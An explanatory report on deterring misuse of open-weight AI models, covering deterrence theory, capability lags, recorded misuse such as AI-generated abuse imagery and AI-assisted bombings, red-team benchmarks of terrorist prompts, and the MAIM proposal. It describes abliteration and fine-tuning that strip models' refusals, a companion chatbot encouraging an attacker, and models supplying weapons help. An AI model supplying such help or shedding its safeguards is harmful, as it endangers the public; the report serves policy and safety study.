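# Deterring individuals and small groups from misusing openly available AI models

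## What does it mean to deter misuse of an open AI model?

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by making them expect that it will fail or that the consequences will outweigh the benefits. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the aim was to deter the leaders of rival states. Since AI companies began to publish powerful models for anyone to download, governments and researchers have faced the same problem with individuals and small groups, who might use such a model for fraud, hacking, weapons or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). States know who their rivals are and can threaten things those rivals value, but nobody may know about a person running a downloaded model at home until the harm comes to light.

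### Open-weight and closed models

The AI model behind a chatbot is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model behaves, and setting them requires long and expensive training. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own website or software interface.

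A model can be open-weight without being open-source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. These omissions hardly matter for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to use and adapt the model.

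The provider of a closed model handles every request, so it can log what people ask, refuse, repair a safeguard that fails, close an account or withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, holds that publishing a model ends these options for good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes how people can pass on copies of a published model and run them on private systems where nobody can monitor them. The maker sees no logs and cannot recall the files. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data to change what it does, and they can often remove its built-in refusals easily. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that makers can enforce one, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes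 in breach of their licence.

Larger models are harder to run privately. The strongest open-weight models need a server full of specialised chips, so many people rent machines or send their requests to a hosting company, which may keep logs even though the model's maker has none. Smaller models run on a good home computer, and they are improving quickly. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

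People have good reasons to want open models. AISI lists private hosting, low running costs, a tool that no provider can change or discontinue, and safety research that requires the weights. Anyone trying to deter misuse is therefore trying to influence a few people among a great many legitimate users, and outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones on the most recent general measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between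 releases. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months by comparing how long a task open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions. If so, the estimate of eight to ten months is closer to the true gap.

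In hacking, a skill that matters directly to misuse, AISI found in July 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) then found that Moonshot's model matched the closed model, from June, on three simulated networks. These results don't measure the gap in biology or chemistry.

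AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag also limits what a closed provider can achieve by refusing a request, since a person willing to wait may find the same ability in a downloadable model within a few months.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence changes what a person expects to happen if they misuse a model, without removing their means or their wish to do it. Suppose someone plans to use a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers. Police could take away the means by seizing the laptop, or a court could do so by sending the person to prison. A friend could take away the wish by persuading the person that attacking a hospital is wrong. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* quotes Snyder, an American political scientist, making the contrast in military terms: deterrence works on an enemy's intentions,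 while defence reduces the enemy's capability. One arrest can both stop an offender and deter others who read about it.

In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to combine the two ideas in a single theory. The division of deterrence into two kinds comes from Snyder's work in this period. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as prison or a fine. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making it look unlikely to succeed, or too difficult or expensive to attempt, as when a bank holds every large transfer to a new account for a day.

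Yamashita, following Snyder, rates the damage threatened by punishment as high but the chance of suffering it as generally low, and rates denial the opposite way. In the Cold War, a government might hesitate to carry out a nuclear threat because its enemy could strike back. A court doesn't fear retaliation from a fraudster, but the chance of punishment is still low because the police must first find out who did it. The bank's delay applies to everyone who tries, so no one has to identify the fraudster first.

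Snyder conceded that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A payment firm that checks customers' identities makes stolen money harder to collect and also gives the police a name to investigate. The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat of harm works only if the harm depends on what the target does, so the target needs some assurance that holding back will avoid it. A person who expects to go to prison whatever they do has no reason to hold back.

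### A rule for the decision

Both kinds of deterrence fit into one inequality. A person attempts the act if

*pB + E > C + qS*

The left side is what the person expects to gain and the right side is what they expect to lose. Every term is that person's own estimate, which may be wrong.

| Term | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | perceived chance that the act succeeds | denial lowers it |
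| *B* | value of success | attacks on the beliefs that justify the act may lower it |
| *E* | value of the attempt itself, such as excitement, revenge or attention | attacks on the beliefs that justify the act may lower it |
| *C* | cost of trying, in money, time and effort | denial raises it |
| *q* | perceived chance of punishment | punishment raises it, through better detection and tracing |
| *S* | loss that punishment brings | punishment raises it, through heavier penalties |

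Deterrence by delegitimisation means attacking the beliefs that make an act seem justified to the actor or the actor's supporters, and it is close to ordinary persuasion. Indirect deterrence means threatening others the actor depends on, which changes the same terms through them. For example, a hosting company that fears a lawsuit may start checking its customers, which raises *C* and *q* for anyone who wanted to use its services.

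The inequality resembles one for deterring states. Yamashita gives a formula by the political scientist Alexander George in which, with the letters changed to match the table, deterrence is likely to succeed when *qS* > (1 − *q*)*B*. George's version has a single probability, so the aggressor either suffers retaliation or enjoys the gains. The rule above reduces to it if *E* and *C* are zero and *p* equals 1 − *q*. Misuse of a model requires two separate probabilities because a fraudster can take the money and go to prison two years later, or fail and never be noticed.

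Cheap open models are relevant to *C*. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far through the network.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a fraudster who wants only money plans one scam, using a model on a private machine to write the messages. The fraudster sees a 30% chance of making $20,000, and preparation costs $1,000. The scam itself brings no enjoyment, so *E* is zero. The fraudster thinks that 2 in 100 people who try this end up in court, and counts prison, a criminal record and lost wages as a loss of $100,000. The expected gain is 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 and the expected loss is $1,000 + 0.02 × $100,000 = $3,000, so the fraudster goes ahead.

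| Change to one term | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $6,000 | $3,000 | attempts |
| *q* rises from 2% to 6% | $6,000 | $7,000 | holds back |
| *S* doubles to $200,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | attempts |
| *p* falls from 30% to 10% | $2,000 | $3,000 | holds back |
| *C* triples to $3,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | attempts |

The decision flips if *q* rises above 5%, *S* above $250,000 or *C* above $4,000, or if *p* falls below 15%. In the arithmetic, multiplying *q* by 2.5 has the same effect as multiplying *S* by 2.5, but whether real offenders respond equally to both is an empirical question.

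The choice of model also affects whether the scam is worth trying. If the fraudster had only a 12% chance of success without a model, the expected gain would be $2,400 and the scam would not be worth trying. The gap between 12% and 30% is the model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what the person could do with other available sources. Now suppose the fraudster had to use a closed model and believed that the provider's logs raised the chance of punishment, *q*, to 6%. The scam would again not be worth trying, but a private copy of an open model would bring *q* back to 2% and make it worthwhile.

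Punishment deters even less when the fraudster can repeat the scam, and automation makes repetition easy. Suppose the fraudster runs twenty such scams, each with a 6% chance of leading to punishment, and expects the same single sentence however many scams are discovered. The twenty scams bring an expected $100,000 after costs. The chance that at least one leads to punishment is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, so the expected loss from punishment is about $71,000. The threat that was enough to deter a single scam is therefore too weak to deter all twenty. This result assumes that the sentence stays fixed and that the police arrive only after the last scam. An early arrest, or courts that add years for each victim, would change it.

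*E* matters most where denial is the main tool. At *p* = 10% the fraudster gives up, but someone who would pay $2,000 for the thrill or the attention has an expected gain of $4,000 against the same $3,000 loss, and tries anyway. Deterring that person requires *p* below 5%, whereas below 15% was enough for the fraudster. Someone who valued the attempt itself at more than $3,000 would go ahead even at *p* = 0, so defenders would have to raise *C* or *q* as well. Threats of punishment barely affect people for whom *S* is close to zero, such as the terrorists "willing to die" in an argument that Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* sets out.

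### Where the rule fails

People can be wrong about every term. If the police triple the share of fraudsters they catch and no fraudster hears of it, fraudsters will still act as if *q* were 2%. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* puts perception at the centre of the theory, arguing that what deters is the perceived cost of punishment multiplied, in effect, by its perceived probability. Even the sign of *S* can be wrong. In one of Jervis's cases, Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the warring factions there raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. A teenager who wants notoriety may likewise welcome a widely reported arrest. Jervis suspects that misjudging whether a threat is credible does more damage than misjudging what the other side values, but admits that scholars know little about how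 people form such judgements.

Errors about *p* can encourage attempts as well as deter them. A person who trusts a model's confident but mistaken advice may think success is likely and make an attempt that a better-informed person would have skipped. Even a failed attempt may hurt someone.

The rule also assumes that the person weighs the consequences at all. That is reasonable for fraud, which takes preparation, but much less reasonable for someone who acts in rage or despair. Such a person gives little weight to a penalty that might come in two years compared with something they want tonight. A model that cuts a week of preparation to an hour may also leave them less time to reconsider.

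An analyst can account for any act afterwards by assuming that *E*, the value the person placed on the attempt, was high enough, but the inequality then explains nothing. An estimate of *E* is useful only if it comes from evidence that existed before the act, such as what the person wrote or whether they planned an escape.

Finally, the inequality compares the act with doing nothing, but people usually have other options. The fraudster's scam is worth $3,000 after expected losses. If an old-fashioned telephone scam would be worth $2,500, the fraudster will switch to it once *p* for the first plan falls below 27.5%, well above the 15% at which the first plan stops being profitable. Criminologists call this displacement. By lowering *p*, the bank has deterred one scam, but the fraudster now targets someone else by phone.

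## What harm have individuals and small groups done with AI models so far?

Open models are the main tool for producing AI-generated sexual images of children, a well-documented form of misuse. Fraud victims rarely learn which model the criminal used. The best-known hacking cases and the 2025 attacks in Las Vegas and Delhi involved closed models. Headlines tend to call all of these "AI" misuse, so readers can't tell whether a provider could have logged the activity.

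Misuse of closed models comes to light more easily because a provider that spots it can publish the case, while misuse of a private copy of an open model may never be counted. Incident reports also most often name the major AI companies, which TIME finds unsurprising because those companies dominate the market. A short list of open-model cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

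### Sexual imagery

The main figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts search for such material and take reports from the public. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025. Reports containing such material rose more slowly, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated imagery between January and June than in all of 2025.

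The 260-fold increase is so large in large part because the starting number was tiny. IWF notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, so the count starts just before the technology spread. Reports rose about two and a half times, which is probably a better guide to how fast the whole problem grew. IWF also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Counts of files and reports are also a poor measure of the number of offenders, since one person with a working model can make hundreds of videos.

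The AI videos are also more extreme. Analysts placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. Some of the gap could come from where the analysts searched, but it is large. Offenders also victimise real children again by fine-tuning models on photographs of their abuse.

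A 2026 working paper of the Council of the EU lists the image models used on dark-web forums. They are openly published, general-purpose models from well-known companies. One dates from 2022 and still has many users.

Few offenders who make child sexual abuse images with AI need technical skill, because others supply the tools. Euronews (2026) reports on a study that found offenders trading custom models on the dark web and developing them together. One advertisement offered lessons in making the images. The study also found a few well-known creators with advanced skills and many people who use finished applications. British legislation on image generators is aimed at suppliers, while American prosecutors in 2024 accused an individual, Steven Anderegg, of producing such images with an open model.

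Not all of this happens on private machines. In 2025, the IWF found AI-generated CSAM on AI companion sites and in advertisements on mainstream social media. Even if the model behind a website is open, the site's operator can keep records and receive a court order. Deterrence can therefore depend as much on who runs the model as on whether its weights are public.

### Fraud and hacking

Fraud is the hardest category to sort by whether the model was open or closed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, lists convincing phishing messages, invented identities, forged documents and fake charities among the uses of generative AI. It predicts that AI will increase attempts at fraud, but that not all extremist groups are likely to profit, since most are less capable than professional criminals.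 A bank can establish that a document is forged without learning what produced it. Unless police seize the fraudster's devices or a provider discloses an account, investigators can't tell whether the model was open or closed.

Hacking has produced clearer cases. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its closed coding assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic's own monitoring exposed the operation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a larger campaign that used the same tool. TIME cites that campaign as a sign that AI has become useful to attackers, but Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, so it is poor evidence about individuals.

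Open models have also appeared in real attacks. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to an open Chinese model and ran the commands the model returned. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The attackers reached the model through a public hosting service, so even in this case someone else was running it. The case shows that open models are good enough to build into malware, but not how many lone criminals use them.

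Tests of what models can do fill some of that gap. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The evaluators tested the version that Moonshot itself was running, with its safety training intact, so their results describe the model before anyone had tried to remove its refusals.

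That gap narrowed within months, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in a later AISI test. Size still limits private use, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer to run.

### Violent attacks

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tracks public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 cases by July 2026, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker includes plots that never led to an attack. It counts cases based on whether someone used AI, so the death toll can include people the attacker would have killed without it. The published total doesn't separate open from closed tools.

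*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. Its count is lower partly because it covers only Europe and North America and excludes mass violence without an extremist motive. Some of the better-known cases are below.

| Case | Tool, as reported | Open or closed |
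|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | closed |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | an AI chat application | unknown |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | generative AI | not stated |
| New York, June 2025 | "AI", in the suspect's words | not stated |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT and YouTube | closed |
| Montreal, August 2026 | AI, according to police | not stated |

Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in Las Vegas just before the truck he had brought blew up outside the Trump hotel. Fortune (2025) reports that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said in a statement, preserved in the AI Incident Database (an archive of reported harms), that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. If so, the model added little to what a search engine would have provided,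 though OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion.

A car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs killed Guy Edward Bartkus, the main suspect, and injured four other people. According to the US Justice Department, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched explosives. Officials did not name the application, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and the database still lists it as unnamed. It could have been an ordinary closed chatbot or an app built on an open model. The attack also depended on a human helper. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, shipped large quantities of chemicals and stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks.

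The suspects in the bombing near Delhi's Red Fort were a small group connected to a larger movement. According to CSIS, a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026 alleges that the main accused, whom investigators linked to al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent, learned about making an explosive device from YouTube and ChatGPT. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism also concluded that the group had used ChatGPT. Because the accused allegedly had video instructions too, it is hard to tell how much ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

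According to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare the attack. GNET also reports that a man arrested in New York for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks said AI had helped him make it. GNET considers it difficult to determine the specific effect of AI in such cases. In Montreal, police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, but few details are public.

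A chatbot can also encourage an attacker. On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. He got company and approval from it, which in the decision rule raise *E*, the value of the attempt itself, more than *p*, the chance of success.

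None of these cases shows that an attacker used a private copy of an open model. Livelsberger and the Delhi suspects used a service whose provider could log their questions, so they either didn't expect anyone to act on the logs in time or didn't think about it. Using an open model would have deprived the police of useful evidence, but attackers evidently don't always care enough about secrecy to look for one.

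### What models tell a would-be attacker

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism also published a benchmark that tests how AI models respond to requests a terrorist might make. The testers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 open and four closed. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. The testers either stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. To judge uplift, they compared the answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time.

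Tech Against Terrorism found that about a third of the models' responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Models refused fully in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and with 42% of the same requests when presented as research. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about some simpler weapons. The attacks in the table above were mostly conventional, which supports the argument in Breaking Defense (2026) that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

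Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how safe its answers were. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest. However, two open models that third parties had altered to remove the tendency to refuse, a process called abliteration, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, but one would expect high compliance from models altered this way.

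The organisation calls its results a conservative floor because it covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse and never pressed a model that refused. That is fair for how often models comply, but not for harm, since the testers graded text and nobody tried to act on it. The rankings are also rough, because each model answered about 90 prompts. A model that helped with a third of them has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

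The main finding was that models were willing to help in about a third of responses. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) and ICCT both misreport this as a third of models. The proportion of models that sometimes help is higher, as 15 of the 27 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources.

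A larger test followed in October, with more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. Because one bad answer among hundreds is enough to fail, the two tests can't be compared to see whether models are getting safer. The strict standard makes sense for a closed provider whose user will keep asking until something works. For an open model, the test covers only the version as released, and users may have removed its refusals.

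### How much difference the models make

A list of attackers who used a model can't show how much the model helped them. If a model raised an attack's chance of success from 10% to 15% (invented figures), about five more of every 100 attempts would succeed, but investigators couldn't tell which five. Sceptics and those who expect much worse harm therefore rely mostly on terrorists' past behaviour and tests of the models.

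CSIS expects AI models to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but it doesn't expect a surge of sophisticated attacks. It argues that terrorist groups usually avoid untried methods, because a bomb that fails wastes scarce money and may expose the group. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the last decade. Much of the information a model offers is already online, and many attacks fail for reasons that advice can't fix, such as stress, inexperience and poor logistics. CSIS adds that modest gains still matter where lone actors are already dangerous.

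The point about online information is weaker than it looks. Tech Against Terrorism tested it by comparing chatbot responses with web searches, and about a third of the responses still went further than the searches. Single-question tests also don't measure the effect of a long conversation, in which a chatbot can correct a mistake, suggest the next step and reassure someone who is hesitating. CSIS itself worries about chatbots that validate grievances and encourage commitment.

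The argument that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools is stronger, but it will soon stop being a reason to doubt that they will use open models, because a small downloaded model is cheap and increasingly simple to use. CSIS reports that on 26 May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models, many from independent developers with little incentive to add safeguards. Most are presumably variants of far fewer originals, and the total doesn't show how many extremists have downloaded one. Still, terrorists who adopt whatever is common and easy will probably adopt these models too. That wouldn't necessarily make their attacks succeed more often, because the sceptics' points about stress and logistics still hold.

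Antonia Juelich, a researcher who studied former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria, found strong enthusiasm for AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. According to The Decoder, Juelich judges that this use "remains conventional", but some former members said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Boko Haram is a large armed organisation with territory and money, so its experience may not apply to individuals or small groups.

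The two sides differ most over what could happen in biology. CSIS accepts that advanced models increasingly beat trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but replies that a weapon also requires materials, equipment and skills that people learn by doing. Al-Qaeda spent significant resources on chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never demonstrated a serious capability.

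*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is better evidence about skill than any written test, because participants had to do the laboratory work, but a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect. The models also date from mid-2025. Open models have trailed closed ones by less than a year on general measures, so the models anyone can download in December 2026 are probably more capable than the ones these novices used.

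Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) represent the more worried side in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October. They note that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, describes two hypothetical scenarios, and ends with nine predictions about how the first attack may occur. Unlike most warnings in this field, the predictions are framed so that events could prove them wrong.

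CSIS and the Belfer paper could both be right, because CSIS is mainly describing the typical attack and the Belfer paper the first exceptional one. It would count strongly against CSIS's forecast if inexperienced attackers began to succeed markedly more often, or with weapons that had previously been beyond their abilities. A year without an exceptional attack would count much less against the Belfer paper's concern, because a rare event can be likely over a decade and still not happen in most years.

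## Which assumptions of deterrence between states fail for a lone user?

Governments would rather discourage AI-assisted attacks than investigate them afterwards, whether the attacks prove mostly ordinary or occasionally catastrophic. Deterrence theory was built for rival governments, and several of its assumptions fail for a person running a model at home. However, one condition that worried Cold War governments is easier to meet against an individual.

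### What deterrence between states requires

Six conditions recur in the work of Schelling and later writers:

1. The deterrer knows who the adversary is and what the adversary values.
2. The deterrer can detect the forbidden act and trace it to whoever committed it.
3. The adversary has something to lose.
4. The adversary has heard the threat and believes it.
5. The adversary weighs costs against gains.
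6. The adversary expects to avoid the penalty by holding back.

Identifying an adversary is not enough to coerce it. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, argues that a government also needs good intelligence about what the other side fears and how much pain it will accept. American efforts to coerce North Vietnam in the 1960s failed because the United States lacked this knowledge. North Vietnam coerced the United States instead, by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

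To believe a threat, someone must believe that the deterrer is both able and willing to carry it out. Cold War governments worried most about willingness. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted they would defend France. A threat also fails against someone who can't hear it, understand it or control themselves.

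The sixth condition is assurance, which every threat needs. Schelling notes that libraries and tax offices offer forgiveness when they try to recover overdue books and unpaid taxes. Without forgiveness, people who are already late would have less reason to come forward.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, adds that the deterrer must draw a line that the adversary has to cross to do the harm, and must be able to see when the adversary crosses it. An adversary who can advance in small steps may never give the deterrer a clear reason to respond.

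Even if a threat meets all these conditions, nobody can be sure it worked because, as Biddle points out, an enemy who doesn't attack may never have intended to.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the best-known attempt to apply these ideas to AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could have answered a nuclear attack with one of its own. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

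Suppose one state tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If it succeeds and stays in control, it could dominate every other state. If it loses control, the system could endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens its rivals, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project. They could begin by secretly interfering with it, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to start, and may accept inspections to show that its data centres are harmless.

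The prospect of sabotage lowers *p*, the perceived chance of success in the decision rule, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. It becomes partly deterrence by punishment if the sabotage spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

The size of the projects makes the threat possible. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that can't move and are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

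The main objection is that rivals may not see enough of each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than competing American models. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to report it, or take place across many laboratories. Spying could raise tensions, since a rival can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its work or steal it.

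The United States might attack for no reason if it misread a Chinese stockpile of ordinary cloud computing chips as a bid for superintelligence, or respond too late if it missed a real bid.

MIRI's essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can restore a saved copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

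In reply to the worry about detection, Hendrycks gives fully automated AI research as an example of a line that rivals could watch. He argues that thousands of AI systems doing this research would probably need months to reach superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent, which gives those rivals a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. But that incentive doesn't help them detect what another state is doing.

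Open-weight models make it easier for governments to observe each other's progress in AI. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese firms that publish their models give American intelligence a direct view of their progress. Publication can therefore help governments deter each other while making individuals harder to deter.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect MAIM to be temporary even if it works. Algorithms and hardware keep improving outside the largest data centres, so developers will eventually be able to advance without those centres. A state's project would then be small, private and difficult to find, which are the features that make a home user hard to deter.

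### Why the strategy treats terrorists differently

Hendrycks and colleagues don't extend MAIM to terrorists. They rely instead on nonproliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands much as governments restrict access to nuclear material. They reason that threats can restrain a superpower's intentions, but that it is safer to limit what terrorists are able to do. Others have dismissed deterrence of terrorists altogether, often because they consider terrorists irrational, a view that Trager and Zagorcheva dispute.

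In Schelling's terms, nonproliferation is closer to brute force than to coercion. A locked door stops a burglar who has never heard of the law and has nothing to lose. The method needs none of the six conditions, but it does need a point at which someone can withhold the means. Hendrycks and colleagues identify three:

- Chips: governments track the most powerful AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them. Chips could also report their location or stop working outside approved places.
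- Model weights: AI companies protect them from theft.
- Safeguards: AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users ask and check who their customers are.

Publishing a model's weights removes the second of these protections for that model, because there is nothing left to steal. Security still matters for the stronger models that companies keep private, because it preserves the lag between closed and open models.

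A company can enforce safeguards on an open model only if it runs the model. A hosting firm can screen requests much as OpenAI screens requests to ChatGPT. Users who run the model on their own machines avoid that screening and can also remove the refusals trained into the model.

Safety tests also become outdated. MIRI points out in its essay that further training and better supporting software can extend a model's abilities after release, in ways its developers can't fully foresee. Only the provider of a closed model can respond by adding restrictions.

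### How much protection the hardware gives

Of the three levers, only control of chips still works on private copies, and only for large models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, if compressed to half a byte each, would fill 1.4 terabytes, about 58 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Smaller models run on gaming hardware that millions of people already own and that export controls on specialised AI chips don't cover.

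The cost of renting computing power is a stronger barrier to plans that need more of it. At the prices AISI estimated, a thousand long attempts at a simulated network attack would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost might prevent a lone hacker from attacking a thousand networks with GLM-5.2, the stronger model, but it wouldn't prevent one attack. A person who wants a few answers about explosives needs so little computing power that the price is irrelevant.

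The hardware requirement also delays home users, though not by much. If models for consumer hardware trail the best ones by at most a year, and large open models trail by three or four months, the need for expensive hardware adds at most eight or nine months. The delay shrinks as hardware gets cheaper, because the published files remain available.

The more lasting benefit of renting may be the records it creates. A person who runs a large model on someone else's server has an account, a payment method and perhaps a history of requests. That person can still use the model, but the records give investigators somewhere to start. The records also make the user easier to deter, provided the user knows the company keeps them.

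### A person running a model at home

The table compares a rival state with a person who runs a model entirely on their own machine and a small group that rents computing power or buys materials.

| Condition | Rival state | Person at home | Small group with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known adversary | holds | fails | weakens |
| Traceable act | mostly holds | fails for use of the model, weakens for the harm | weakens |
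| Something to lose | holds | holds for most people | holds for most members |
| Threat heard and believed | willingness in doubt | ability in doubt | ability in doubt, but less so |
| Weighs costs | usually holds | varies | varies |
| Restraint avoids the penalty | weakens in a crisis | holds before any crime, weakens afterwards | holds before any crime, weakens afterwards |

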